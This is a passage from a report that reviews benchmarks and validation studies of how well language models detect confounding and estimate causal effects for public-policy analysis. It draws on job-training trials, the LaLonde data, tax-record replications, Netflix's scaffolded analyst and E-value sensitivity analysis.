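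GPT-5.3's estimates were also better than the 38% figure suggests. In 83% of the questions, the estimate fell inside the 95% confidence interval of the reference answer, and the model and the reference found statistically significant effects in opposite directions in only two questions. The estimates are less useful to someone who wants a yes or no answer, because in about one question in five the model and the reference disagreed about whether the effect was distinguishable from zero. An estimate from an incomplete design can also be close by luck, since omitting a confounder biases the estimate little if the confounder happens to be weak in that dataset, but can bias it a lot in another.

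The column on controls is the most relevant to confounding. GPT-5.3 left out required controls in 42 answers and included harmful ones, such as variables that the program itself affects, in 10. One answer did both. The controls were wrong in 30 of the 89 answers to questions on difference-in-differences and instrumental variables.

Two of the omissions concern a study of whether gender quotas in parliament change public health spending. The reference analysis adjusts for five earlier characteristics of each country, including its trade, oil and foreign aid. Countries that adopt quotas may also receive more aid, which can raise health spending with or without a quota. GPT-5.3 made no adjustments. This has some justification because difference-in-differences already removes fixed differences between countries, but it doesn't account for differences that change over time.

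In another mistake, GPT-5.3 came closer to overlooking unmeasured confounding. One study examined whether growing up with sisters affects men's views on women's roles. Parents' attitudes might influence both how many children they have and what their sons believe, and a survey may not record those attitudes. The researchers used the sex of the next-younger sibling, which is close to random, as an instrument for the share of siblings who were sisters. GPT-5.3 identified the right treatment and outcome but proposed no instrument and assumed that the recorded variables captured all the confounding.

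Older models also struggled with controls. *CauSciBench*, by Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, tested models from 2024 and 2025 on more than 300 questions from published studies, textbook examples and simulations. The table shows results for four OpenAI models on the published studies. The method score, from 0 to 100, is higher when a model chooses a method when it applies and not otherwise.

| Model (release year) | Method score | Controls right |
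|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (2024) | 18 | 49% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 47 | 49% |
| GPT-5 mini (2025) | 54 | 55% |
| o3 (2025) | 65 | 52% |

The stronger models were much better at choosing a method, but hardly better at choosing what to adjust for. Real studies were also harder than textbook examples or simulations. GPT-5 mini's method score averaged 54 on real studies and 82 on each of the other two, so results from clean data probably overstate a model's ability.

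When unsure, the models often fell back on ordinary regression. *CauSciBench* describes this as defaulting to methods that capture correlation instead of causation. One of its questions is "What is the effect of education on earnings?" The data file for this question has eight columns, one of which records whether the person's county has a four-year college. The reference answer uses that column as an instrument for schooling, although the question gives no indication that an instrument is needed. An ordinary regression of wages on schooling would compare people who may also differ in ability and family background, neither of which is in the file.

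By contrast, some of the questions from Sawarni and colleagues contain hints about the study design. One asks for the effect of voting in one election on voting in the next, among people whose turnout changed because of "the study's experimental encouragement". This phrase practically names the instrumental-variable design, and hints raised scores a lot in CausalPitfalls. GPT-5.3 would therefore probably score lower than 81% on questions in an official's own words.

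### The infant health questions

GPT-5.3 chose the right design in only 16 of 40 questions on selection on observables, the design that an official with a spreadsheet most often has to rely on. In the other 24, it mistook selection on observables for a randomized trial. Sawarni and colleagues report that all 24 concern the Infant Health and Development Program, so the low score is best read as one repeated mistake. Of the 16 questions where GPT-5.3 chose the right design, it got everything right in 12. Without the infant health questions, its overall score for choosing a design rises from 81% to 94%, and its score for getting everything right rises from 38% to 44%.

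Of the 28 failed answers on selection on observables, 24 were about infant health. Those questions ask whether home visits by specialists improved infants' cognitive scores. The description lists 25 characteristics recorded at the start, including birth weight and the mother's education, and doesn't mention random assignment. GPT-5.3 nevertheless treated the data as a randomized trial and, according to Sawarni and colleagues, adjusted for nothing. That can't be true of all 24 answers, because only 20 of the 28 had wrong controls. Even if all four answers on other topics were among those 20, at least 16 of the infant health answers had wrong controls. The other four to eight must have listed the right controls under the wrong design.

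The program was a randomized trial for premature babies with low birth weight, but the comparison in the file is no longer randomized. *Doing Great at Estimating CATE?* (Curth and van der Schaar, 2021) explains that the statistician Jennifer Hill altered the trial data in 2011 to test statistical methods. She removed the treated children whose mothers were not white, which left 139 treated and 608 untreated children. This made race a confounder and, as *β-Intact-VAE* (2021) points out, also unbalanced characteristics correlated with race, such as birth weight. Hill then replaced the children's real scores with simulated ones, which ensures that selection on observables holds, according to *Asymmetrical Latent Representation for Individual Treatment Effect Modeling* (2025).

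Sawarni and colleagues think that the word "assignment" in the question misled the model. The model could also have recognized the 25 characteristics and repeated descriptions of the trial from its training data. The file is among the most widely used in causal inference research, and many descriptions of it don't mention the alteration. *Federated Estimation of Causal Effects from Observational Data* (2021) describes the 747 altered records as a randomized study, and causal-learn's *Benchmarks*, a list of datasets hosted by Carnegie Mellon University, labels the data "interventional".

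But recall could just as easily have led to the right answer, since researchers use this file mainly to test methods of adjustment and often describe how Hill made it. In *Are LLMs Capable of Data-based Statistical and Causal Reasoning?*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2024) included the file in an earlier benchmark, QRData, where they name the program and call the 25 columns "the confounders". QRData was one of the starting points for the textbook questions in the newer benchmark, whose makers checked the wording of those questions for clues to the answers. Asking the 24 questions again without the word "assignment", and then with the program disguised, would help separate the two explanations.

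If the wording was the cause, officials have reason for concern, because agencies use "assigned" for many kinds of decisions, including nonrandom ones. For example, a caseworker may assign a family to a home visitor because the family is struggling. An advisor that mistakes this for random assignment will tell the official to trust the raw comparison without adjusting for anything.

The mistake may have had little effect on the estimates in this file. Half of the 40 estimates were within about 4% of the reference, and only 16 of the questions came from other sources, so at least some of the infant health estimates were that close. But in the job-training table, the same mistake would turn a gain of 10 points into a loss of 14.

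The answer key also has a gap. The file includes untreated children of nonwhite mothers but no treated ones, which Curth and van der Schaar call incomplete overlap. The data can support an estimate of the effect on the treated children, but estimating an average effect over all 747 children requires extrapolation. A careful advisor would say so, but the required answer format has no place for that warning.

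### Planning an evaluation without data

Before collecting any data, officials also ask how to evaluate a policy. *InterveneBench* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests models on this question using 744 published studies on subjects such as housing, health and employment. The model reads about the policy, its setting and the aim of the research, then proposes a study design with the variables, the assumptions and the checks that would support them. A grader compares the proposal with the published design and scores it from 0 to 1, with partial credit. To limit the effect of memorization, Shi and colleagues set aside 74 papers published in 2025 as the test set.

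GPT-5.1 had the highest overall score of the twelve models, 0.578. It scored 0.652 on controls but only 0.493 on choosing the statistical model, which here means the broad design. Claude Sonnet 4 had the best score on that part, 0.541. Of the 74 test papers, 42 use difference-in-differences. If the main scores come from all 74, as the set-up implies, a model that always answered "difference-in-differences" would be right 57% of the time. Partial credit makes the comparison rough, but the scores give little evidence that these models could match a design to a policy.

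Some of the difficulty comes from the task itself. One of the published studies used regression discontinuity to measure how government support affected the survival of rural grocery stores. That design works only if the support depended on a cut-off and someone kept records of stores on both sides of it. A model without the data might sensibly suggest difference-in-differences and lose points for it. Also, only three of the 74 papers use matching, the one method in the test that relies mainly on selection on observables. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how the models would handle a file like the job-training one.

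Shi and colleagues then placed each model in a scaffold called STRIDES, in which seven agents divide up the work. One proposes a theory, another chooses a method, others simulate data and run the analysis, and a critic sends weak designs back. GPT-5.1's overall score rose to 0.665 and its score for controls to 0.842. All the other models also improved overall, but seven of the twelve got worse at choosing controls. Shi and colleagues suggest that the agents tend toward minimal designs because their code has to run. If they are right, a scaffold can make an analysis tidier but more confounded, because a regression still runs when necessary controls are left out.

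### Predicting which way an effect went

Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *EconCausal*, extracted 10,490 findings from 2,595 papers in leading economics and finance journals. In the basic task, a model reads a description of the setting, a treatment and an outcome, and answers whether the treatment raised the outcome, lowered it, had no significant effect or had mixed effects. It does not have to propose a study design. Gemini 3 Flash answered 88% of the economics questions correctly and GPT-5.2 answered 77%.

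This test measures what a model predicts about a policy before seeing any data. It doesn't test whether the model can detect confounding, since the published authors have already dealt with that as best they could. The description often includes their design too. A question on New Jersey's minimum wage, for instance, mentions the comparison with restaurants in eastern Pennsylvania. The models' predictions lean heavily toward finding an effect. Averaged over the models, accuracy was 72% for positive effects and 56% for negative ones, but 19% for mixed effects and under 10% where the study had found no significant effect. A study can also find no significant effect because it was too small, so some answers that disagree with the paper may still be right about the policy. Even so, if an official had asked about a program that made no difference, most of these models would probably have answered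 that it had an effect.

Examples in the prompt also influenced the models' answers. Lee and colleagues showed the models a finding from one setting and asked about a similar treatment elsewhere. For instance, one prompt described the effect of a subsidy on how many rice farmers in China took up weather insurance, then asked about subsidized health insurance in Massachusetts. The commercial models were right 74% of the time overall but only 41% of the time when the correct answer differed from the example. When the prompt reported a false result for the first setting, their accuracy fell to 37%. An official who mentions that a similar course worked in a neighboring state may unintentionally influence the answer.

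In a separate experiment with GPT-4o, Lee and colleagues removed the description of the setting and added "unknown" as a possible answer, which the model rarely chose. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Leban and colleagues found in tests with simulated data that newer models differ greatly in how often they decline to answer.

### Reproducing an analyst's estimate

The highest score in any of these tests comes from a study by Mathematica, a research firm that works on public programs. Dotter and Shao (2026), in *Trusting your LLM*, describe 35 tasks that use the American Community Survey, a large household survey. The survey is awkward to analyze because analysts have to weight each answer by the number of people the respondent represents. Some tasks ask for a population estimate, and others apply causal methods common in policy research. Each model tried the tasks with and without the ability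 to run code on the data.

Without code, the errors were often large enough to change a decision-maker's conclusion. Nigenda, Dotter and Burns (2026) report in a companion article of the same title that ChatGPT 5.1 got all the causal tasks right with code. Accuracy across models ranged from 75% to 92% on the descriptive tasks and varied more widely on the causal tasks.

A perfect score here is compatible with GPT-5.3's 38% on complete designs. Mathematica compared each answer with its own validated estimate, so the test measures whether a model can match a competent analyst's estimate. Household surveys rarely record why people joined a program, so unmeasured confounding could distort the analyst's estimate and the model's by the same amount, and the two would still agree. The 100% is also based on few questions, because it covers only the causal tasks among the 35.

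Nigenda and colleagues also found that badly labeled variables and weak documentation made every model less accurate. To help a model detect confounding, the documentation has to include when the agency recorded each variable, as the job-training example showed.

### The published study as an answer key

All the tests that score a design compare it with a single reference, although Sawarni and colleagues acknowledge that several designs may be defensible. On the question about schooling and earnings, for example, a model could reject distance to a college as an instrument, arguing that families who live near one differ from other families in ways that also affect earnings. Economists would take that argument seriously, but the model's choice of method would still be scored as wrong.

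QRData gives some idea of how often trained people would agree with such an answer key. Liu and colleagues gave a sample of 50 questions to three graduate students who had taken courses in quantitative reasoning. The students matched the key on 69% of the causal questions, compared with 47% for GPT-4, the best model at the time. Most of their errors were on questions about which of two variables causes the other, which is a different kind of question. Without a similar figure for the newer benchmarks, it is hard to tell how far above 38% a human expert would score.

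Published designs can also be wrong. Sawarni and colleagues chose their political science questions from three large projects that reanalyzed published studies, and kept only those with a clear and defensible design. This makes their answer key more reliable than one based on a random sample of journal articles, but the original researchers may still have missed a confounder. If they did, a model gets no credit for identifying it and can't control for it because the data file doesn't include it, while a model that repeats the omission gets full marks. These tests therefore probably undervalue the ability to identify missing confounders, which officials need most when the data are poor.

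Errors can also enter when researchers turn papers into questions. Lee and colleagues used language models to extract the findings and filter out bad ones. Three economics professors agreed with the filter 74% of the time on whether to accept or reject a finding.

Memorization, by contrast, raises the scores. Most of the studies were online long before the models were trained, and the textbook examples have appeared in many courses. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025) found that models had memorized popular benchmarks for identifying causal relationships, and argues for tests built on research published after a model's training. Liu and colleagues ran a statistical check for memorized text and concluded that QRData was unlikely to be in the training data of the models they checked. Those models dated from 2023 or earlier, and QRData has been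 public since 2024.

Lee and colleagues argue against memorization on different grounds, that the models did about as well on recent papers as on old ones. Accuracy was between 66% and 81% for most years up to 2023 and did not decline after 2015. But recent models could have read papers from any of those years, so memorization would also produce steady accuracy. The 2025 papers that Shi and colleagues set aside are a better safeguard for the models they tested, though not for models trained since.

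Recalling published studies is useful when an official asks about a policy that researchers have already studied. It helps much less with a local program that nobody has evaluated, where the model has to infer from the agency's records how people came to take part.

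## Tests against randomized trials

A randomized trial can estimate a program's effect without anyone having to identify the right confounders. Testers can therefore use it to check an analyst's work. They replace the trial's control group with a non-random comparison group and see whether the analyst can still recover the trial's result. Suppose an agency fills a training course by lottery. A year later, 60% of the winners and 50% of the losers have jobs, so the course raised employment by about 10 percentage points. The tester then replaces the losers with people from a national survey, 75% of whom have jobs, and the course now appears to lower employment by 15 points. The analyst has to recover the gain of about 10 points using whatever the data record about people before the course.

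As in a simulation, the tester knows the effect, though only to within the trial's margin of error. But the people are real, so the confounding can come from something that nobody recorded or thought of. One drawback is that the substitutes usually differ from the participants far more than the people an agency would normally compare them with, such as applicants who dropped out.

### The National Supported Work program

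The economist Robert LaLonde published the best-known test of this kind in 1986, using data from the National Supported Work program. Zhang and Coston later altered job-training records from the same program. The program served women on welfare and men who had been addicted to drugs, had criminal records or had dropped out of high school. It gave them up to 12 months of training in small groups and then tried to find them jobs with outside employers. About 6,600 people took part in the evaluation, and a lottery put roughly half of them in a control group.

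LaLonde kept the trainees but replaced the control group with comparison groups from two national surveys, the Current Population Survey and the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, and then applied the standard methods of his time. With the real control group, all seven of his regression methods estimated the effect on men's 1978 earnings at around $886. With the survey groups, the estimates varied widely, and many were large and negative. Checks of model fit were little help in identifying which estimates agreed with the trial, so an analyst without the trial would have had no good reason to prefer any of the seven.

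Most later work uses a smaller set of the same records. According to Imbens and Xu's *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (2024), the economists Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba recovered LaLonde's data on men in the 1990s and kept the men whose 1974 earnings were on record, 185 trainees and 260 controls. For these men, the effect measured in the trial was $1,794, about twice LaLonde's figure, possibly because a larger share of them had been out of work for a long time.

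The raw comparisons with the surveys are nowhere near that. *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* gives them as −$15,205 for the Panel Study and −$8,498 for the Current Population Survey. An advisor that reported either number would be wrong about the direction of the effect, and wrong about its size by roughly $17,000 or $10,300. The men's situations before the program explain most of this:

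| Men in each group | Trainees | Current Population Survey | Panel Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average age | 26 | 33 | 35 |
| Married | 19% | 71% | 87% |
| Dropped out of high school | 71% | 30% | 31% |
| No earnings in 1975 | 60% | 11% | 10% |
| Average earnings in 1975 | $1,530 | $13,650 | $19,060 |

In 1999, Dehejia and Wahba responded to LaLonde by leaving out most of the survey men. They estimated each man's propensity score, the probability that someone with his recorded characteristics would be a trainee. They dropped survey men who scored lower than every trainee and compared the trainees with the survey men who had similar scores. Their estimates came close to $1,794, and they concluded that the method worked because it used only comparable people.

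The argument has continued, partly because an estimate could match one trial by luck. Imbens and Xu reanalyzed the data and found that once the groups overlap (comparable people exist in both), a range of modern methods gives similar estimates, so the choice of method matters less than the choice of people to compare. But they also ran placebo tests, which repeat the analysis on an outcome that the program can't have affected, in this case earnings in 1975, before these men began training. The right answer is zero, and the survey comparisons generally didn't give zero. Trainees and survey men who looked alike on paper apparently still differed in other ways, so selection on observables probably doesn't hold in these data.

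So several methods can agree, and even come close to the truth, while the assumption behind all of them is false. Imbens and Xu answer LaLonde's question by concluding that methods without a control group can sometimes reproduce a trial's results. A placebo test requires only a record of the outcome from before the program, not a trial, so it is one of the few checks on unmeasured confounding that an advisor could run on an agency's own file.

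### Tax records and 37 trials

In *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins*, Chetty, Fogel and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on 37 randomized trials of 24 job-training and employment programs. They replaced the control groups with data from federal tax records, which cover 327 million adults. The study doesn't test a language model, but it gives an idea of how close any analyst could hope to get to the trial results.

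For each trial, the team selected people who had never taken part but were close in age to the participants and lived in the same counties. The team trained a machine-learning model to predict these people's later earnings from data recorded before the enrollment date, including five years of earnings, industry, age, sex, family and neighborhood. The model then predicted what each participant would have earned without the program. The estimated effect is the participants' actual earnings minus the predicted earnings, averaged over the second to fifth years after enrollment. The team also used a model of who takes part to correct systematic errors in the predictions, but this made little difference here.

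| Program | Effect on yearly earnings in the trial | Estimate from tax records |
|---|---|---|
| Year Up United (training and internships for young adults) | $9,627 | $10,116 |
| Per Scholas (a 15-week computing course) | $8,747 | $8,497 |
| Los Angeles Paid Work Experience (subsidized jobs for welfare recipients) | $2,004 | $1,913 |

Chetty and colleagues chose these three as illustrations, but the agreement was good overall, with a correlation of 0.93 across the 37 trials.

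They do not assume that they removed all the confounding. Motivation, for example, doesn't appear in tax records, and a statistical test firmly rejected the hypothesis that the estimates were unbiased in every trial. They used the trials to measure how large the bias usually is. The two sets of estimates differed by $2,333 (a root mean square, which gives large misses extra weight), but part of that was chance. Chance error was $1,366 in the average earnings of the control groups and $795 in the predictions that replaced them. Removing both leaves the bias:

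√(2,333² − 1,366² − 795²) ≈ $1,717

An estimate from tax records has a total error of $2,073 after adding back the chance error it would normally have, about $1,160. Because the trials were fairly small, their error was $2,126, all of it from chance. The two methods are about equally accurate, assuming that an evaluator without a trial can study more participants than the trials did. With the same number of participants, the error from tax records rises to $2,257.

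An error of $2,073 means a margin of error of about $4,060 either way for a single program. Year Up United's estimate is well above that margin, but the Los Angeles estimate is not. The tax records alone therefore could not have shown that the Los Angeles program worked, even though the estimate happened to be only $91 from the trial result.

### How much depends on the data

The older methods did much worse on the same 37 trials. A regression like LaLonde's had a bias of $4,485, and one with a second year of earnings, as in Dehejia and Wahba's data, had a bias of $3,960. The new method's bias was $1,717, about 60% lower. Chetty and colleagues also varied the data and the analysis separately, so the benefits of improving each can be compared.

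| Bias of the estimates | LaLonde's variables | All the variables |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression, sample the size of a survey | $4,485 | $3,365 |
| Ordinary regression, tax records | $3,746 | $2,698 |
| Machine learning, tax records | $3,279 | $1,717 |

Ordinary regression on the full set of variables had less bias ($2,698) than the machine-learning method on LaLonde's variables ($3,279). Switching from regression to machine learning reduced the bias by $467 with LaLonde's variables and by $981 with the full set. If this carries over to language models, a more capable advisor will help agencies with detailed records much more than agencies with sparse ones.

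Officials often have little data to work with. When Chetty and colleagues gave their machine-learning method only demographic data such as age, sex and marital status, the bias was $10,603. With only location data, it was $13,021. Both are far larger than the effect of most training programs. Using work history alone reduced the bias to $3,822. An advisor given only ages and addresses should therefore ask for past earnings before it calculates anything.

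The analyst's choices still matter. Most of the improvement between the first two rows of the table came from choosing comparison people of the right age in the right counties, and only a little from having more of them. Drastically simplifying the machine-learning model, while keeping all the variables and the whole population, raised the bias from $1,649 to $10,328. A capable language model could plausibly make sensible choices about both the comparison group and the model, but it could not supply the tax records, which the team analyzed inside the Census Bureau's secure system.

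Good records also fail when they omit whatever drives participation. Many adults enroll in training because they have just lost a job, which the previous year's tax return doesn't show. The predictions for the year of enrollment were therefore too high, which would make a program look worse than it was. The problem faded in later years because most people would have recovered anyway. The problem persists in online advertising. Chetty and colleagues cite a 2023 study of Facebook advertisements in which similar methods were badly biased because Facebook chose who saw each advertisement using bidding data that the researchers did not have.

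The $1,717 is also an average over different kinds of programs. When the team left out the welfare-to-work and subsidized-job trials, the estimated bias fell to zero, so the bias in those trials must be well above $1,717. Officials who run programs for welfare recipients should probably allow for an error larger than that. Chetty and colleagues apply the figure only to programs that resemble the ones in the trials, where participants have worked before and admissions are not highly selective.

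The paper discloses that Raj Chetty leads Opportunity Capital, an organization that uses these methods to invest in training programs, so he has an interest in the result. The prediction models never used the control groups' earnings, so nobody could have trained them directly to match the trial results. But many of those results were already public when the team chose its variables and comparison groups. The finding would be more secure if an independent team repeated the exercise on new trials.

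The study also found that the estimated effect of Year Up United two years after enrollment rose from $5,198 for people who joined in 2007 to $12,000 for those who joined in 2017. In one city it more than tripled between 2007 and 2022, and in another it didn't change. An advisor that answered by correctly recalling the famous 2013–2014 trial could therefore still be off by several thousand dollars for a particular city and year.

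### A language model with a fixed procedure

Netflix's researchers gave LaLonde's problem to a language model. Their tool, oci-agent, is a scaffold for estimating effects from records rather than a trial, and the company uses it for more than 100 analyses a month. Most of the published tests use Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-range model from Anthropic.

A human writes the plan, which names the treatment, the outcome and the possible confounders. The model, acting as analyst, fills in a ready-made notebook of tested statistical code and runs it. The model then acts as critic. It reads the results of the checks, points out problems and grades the estimate.

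The two central checks are for balance and overlap. The balance check divides the gap between the groups' averages on each characteristic by the standard deviation. The result should be below 0.2, after the software reweights people to make the groups alike if necessary. For 1975 earnings, the gap between LaLonde's trainees and the Current Population Survey men is about 1.75 before any reweighting. The overlap check tests whether each person's estimated probability of taking part lies between 0.1 and 0.9. If many people fall outside that range, the software drops them, and the critic has to warn that the estimate now covers only the remaining people.

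In the job-training table at the start of this report, 80% of the long-term unemployed and 20% of the recently unemployed enrolled. Both figures pass the overlap check. The balance figure is 1.5 at first and falls to zero after reweighting, so the tool would report a gain of 10 points with no failed checks. The lottery version has the same numbers, so the check results are the same too. If the human had listed the month-three column as a confounder, the tool would again report a gain of 10 points instead of a loss of 14. The critic might object if it noticed what the column meant, but the balance and overlap figures would give it no reason to.

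To find out how much the scaffold contributes, the Netflix team gave the same model the same plan with five levels of support:

| Level | What the model received |
|---|---|
| Prompt only | The plan, a few rows of data and the location of the full file |
| Prompt and data | The plan with the whole dataset pasted in |
| Code | Permission to write and run Python, using any method |
| Code and a named method | The same, with an instruction to use double machine learning, the kind of method Chetty and colleagues used |
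| Full scaffold | The oci-agent notebook and its checks |

### The disguised data

A model's training data may include hundreds of papers that give the effect in LaLonde's data as $1,794, so the team disguised the file. They drew new samples at random from the original records, renamed the columns, and raised or lowered the trainees' later earnings by a fixed amount. This moved the true effect by up to twice its original size in either direction, so it could be anywhere from about −$1,800 to $5,400. A model relying on memory would keep answering $1,794. With the data pasted into the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6's estimates moved by about 80 cents for every dollar of the shift and were almost never very close to $1,794.

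This is good evidence against recitation, and other testers could easily copy the method. However, it is little evidence that a model can detect confounding. The shift changes the trainees' earnings, so even a raw comparison of trainees with survey men would change by the same amount and still be wrong by $10,000 or more. The disguise also doesn't rule out subtler help from memory. A model might recognize the data because it compares a few hundred very poor men with thousands of ordinary earners, and recall which methods work on it.

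On the disguised data, only the full scaffold came reasonably close to the trial's result. The table shows the scaffold's median error in dollars for each comparison group, over 20 samples per group.

| Comparison group | Raw difference | Error of the raw difference | Median error with the full scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current Population Survey | −$8,498 | $10,292 | 19%, or about $340 |
| Panel Study | −$15,205 | $16,999 | 52%, or about $930 |

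The scaffold removed around 95% of the raw error in both cases, but the remaining error could still affect budget decisions. Half of the Panel Study estimates were off by more than $930, and an error of $930 would make a benefit of $1,794 a year look like about $860 or $2,720.

At the other levels, the model couldn't reliably keep its error below $1,794, which is enough to erase the program's effect or double it. This was true even when it could run code and was instructed to use double machine learning. The plan already listed what to adjust for, so the model failed in carrying out the adjustment on groups that barely overlap. An advisor working with real files can therefore identify every confounder and still misestimate the effect by thousands of dollars, whereas in the job-training example the arithmetic is easy once someone has picked the right column.

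### When the critic withholds approval

In the Panel Study task, the critic withheld approval in 19 of the 20 runs because the overlap was so poor. An official would have received an estimate that was typically off by half, with a clear warning not to rely on it, which is about the best anyone could do with that comparison group. But because all 20 samples came from the same records, the result is one correct judgment that held up under resampling.

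A larger test used 231 simulated datasets from a 2016 competition for statisticians. The critic graded 192 of the estimates satisfactory and 39 unsatisfactory. The satisfactory estimates had clearly smaller errors, and their confidence intervals contained the true effect at a rate closer to the stated one. *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* explains that the team asked for the average effect on everyone, which these data often can't support, so that enough of the checks would fail. The critic was therefore mostly separating datasets with good overlap between treated and untreated groups from those with poor overlap. The organizers had built the data so that the recorded variables captured all the confounding, so a critic that could not detect unmeasured confounders would have scored just as well.

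An official who reads "satisfactory" could easily take it to mean more than that. For example, if no column recorded how keen the applicants were, an estimate that was too high because of their keenness could still pass both checks. LaLonde's data present the same difficulty in practice, since placebo tests still raised doubts after Imbens and Xu had ensured overlap.

Netflix also describes a case from its own business, in which it wanted to know whether a new kind of entertainment made subscribers more likely to stay. Without the scaffold, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the defensible choice of an ordinary regression with the listed controls and returned a polished report. With the scaffold, the same model produced an estimate a quarter as large. Most subscribers had almost no chance of trying the new product, and the few who did were probably already unusually keen customers. The regression relied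 on extrapolation to compare the two groups, and nothing in the report would have alerted a manager to this. New public programs also attract eager early participants.

Nobody knows the true effect in that case, so the smaller estimate could still be wrong. The software also dropped subscribers with extreme probabilities, which left a narrower group, so some of the difference between the estimates could reflect real variation between people. The estimate stayed stable over a wide range of cut-offs, which makes it less likely that the trimming produced the result by chance.

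The tool's developers reported these results themselves, and they compared the tool with versions of the model that had less help, not with any rival scaffold. Human experts wrote the plan and listed the confounders, which is the most important part of detecting confounding. The tests therefore show that a scaffold can help a model adjust for confounders it has been given, but not whether the model would have identified them itself.

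### Newer models

Newer models have been released since Claude Sonnet 4.6, but nobody appears to have published a hidden-control-group test of the strongest models of late 2026. The scaffold's advantage may have shrunk, since newer models write better statistical code. But they would still have to work with the same data on the surveyed men, which lacks the same variables.

Netflix used one successor, Claude Sonnet 5, in a test on simulated data of whether a school program's effect differed between groups of students. Without the scaffold, the model's error was smaller than the scaffolded tool's (0.059 against 0.103), but its estimates were essentially uncorrelated with the true differences. Both the true differences and the model's estimates were close to zero. Many public programs also have small effects, so a low average error on them may only mean that the advisor tends to guess "no effect".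 Checking for this requires including some programs with large effects in the test.

*InferenceEvolve* (Wang, Zhao and Chen, 2026), the nearest comparable work, had GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash write programs that estimate effects, then improve those programs over 100 rounds. After each round, the models received the error of their estimates on practice data with known answers. The final scores came from separate data. One set of tasks came from a 2022 competition on simulated health policies, with 58 human entries. GPT-5's first attempt had an error of 33.1, compared with 23.2 for the human entries, and its 90% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 40% of the time. After the practice rounds, the typical program had an error of 18.8, and the best one beat 51 of the 58 human entries.

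Wang and colleagues also used a version of LaLonde's data, but with simulated outcomes, so they did not score answers against the trial result. There, the raw difference between the two groups estimated the average effect better than any of the standard statistical packages did. That would be very unlikely with the survey comparison groups, where the raw difference misses by $10,000 or more, so this version probably contains little confounding. Success on it is therefore weak evidence that a model could correct a raw difference of −$8,498 to the trial's estimate of $1,794.

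The practice rounds require known answers, which an agency doesn't have for its own program. Wang and colleagues tried replacing them with targets calculated from the observed data alone. This worked well on the health-policy data, but on another set of simulated data, even the best resulting computer program was less accurate than a standard package. Such targets also assume selection on observables, so if an important confounder is missing from the data, the practice rounds will steer the models toward the wrong answer.

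## Tests that give the model no data

Officials often have no data to give a language model. They may have only a question, or a consultant's written report that a program worked. A model can still name confounders that nobody measured and judge whether a written evaluation has dealt with confounding. InterveneBench also supplied no data, but it required models to design new studies, whereas these tasks concern existing ones.

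### Confounders in the Coronary Drug Project

The Coronary Drug Project, a trial that ran from 1965 to 1985, tested drugs for men who had survived a heart attack. In the placebo group, men who took their pills as instructed died less often than men who didn't, by 13.1 percentage points. A placebo can hardly prevent deaths, so almost the whole gap must come from other differences between the men. In 1980, adjusting for their recorded characteristics reduced the gap only to 9.4 points. Later analyses, with better-chosen variables and newer methods, reduced it to 2.5 points. Comparing people who finished a training course with people who dropped out can mislead in the same way, because people who persist tend to differ in other ways.

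*Do LLMs Act as Repositories of Causal Knowledge?* (Huntington-Klein and Murray, 2024) used this case to test GPT-4o, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These models are now old, so their scores are only of historical interest. The answer key came from lists of confounders that experts published in 1980, 2016 and 2024. The 2024 experts added factors such as depression, education and alcohol use, and removed others, such as blood pressure and cholesterol, because they found no evidence of a link. The test also included 60 variables from the trial's files that none of the experts chose, such as blood type and hair loss.

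The prompts described the situation without naming the trial and asked about one variable at a time. One version asked directly whether the variable was a confounder. Another asked separately whether it was related to taking the medication and whether it was related to mortality. If the model answered yes to both, the variable counted as a confounder.

The models recognized most of the experts' confounders but also accepted most of the variables the experts had rejected. With the two-part question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet labeled 80% to 86% of the experts' choices as confounders, along with 65% to 74% of the rejected variables. If half the columns in a file were confounders, a column the model picked would have about a 54% chance of being one, compared with 50% for a column picked at random. When asked directly, the models more often picked the variables that the 2024 experts had removed than the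 ones those experts had added.

The answers were also unstable. Reordering the multiple-choice options changed the classification of 37% of the variables for Claude and 66% for GPT-4o. When GPT-4o answered the same two-part question ten times, it gave the same classification every time for only 40% of the variables.

The answer key has faults. The rejected variables include the number of cigarettes smoked per day, although cigarette smoking is on the experts' list. They also include shortness of breath at night, a symptom of heart failure that could plausibly affect both pill-taking and survival. The test counts these reasonable answers as mistakes, so the models were probably somewhat better than their scores. But errors in the key would not make the answers change with the order of the options.

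### How strong a confounder would have to be

An official can't tell from a list of confounders, even a good one, whether any of them matters. A confounder distorts a comparison only to the extent that it differs between the groups and affects the outcome. In the job-training table, the share of long-term unemployed people differed between the groups by 60 points, which distorted the result by 24 points. If the share had differed by only 2 points, the distortion would have been 0.8 points, too small to matter, but length of unemployment would have sounded just as plausible on a list.

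The E-value, which the statisticians Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017, measures how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain away a result. Its formula uses the risk ratio (RR), which is the outcome rate among participants divided by the rate among nonparticipants, adjusted for the recorded confounders.

To derive it, suppose that the program does nothing and that a hidden factor produces the whole risk ratio. The factor is A times as common among participants as among others, and it multiplies the chance of the outcome by G. The distortion is largest when every participant has the factor, in which case a share 1/A of the others have it. The participants' rate is then G times the rate for people without the factor, and the others' rate is 1 + (G − 1)/A times that rate. Dividing one by the other gives the largest risk ratio that the factor could produce:

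AG / (A + G − 1)

The E-value is the strength needed if both links are equally strong. Setting A and G equal to E gives E² / (2E − 1) = RR, or E² − 2RR·E + RR = 0. The larger solution is:

E = RR + √(RR(RR − 1))

For a risk ratio of 1.8, the E-value is 1.8 + √(1.8 × 0.8) = 1.8 + 1.2 = 3.0. In a hypothetical example, 54% of trainees find work and 30% of other people do, which is a ratio of 1.8. All the trainees are keen to work, but only a third of the others are. If 54% of keen people and 18% of the rest find work, the others' overall rate is 54% × 1/3 + 18% × 2/3 = 30%. The figures would therefore be the same even if the course had no effect.

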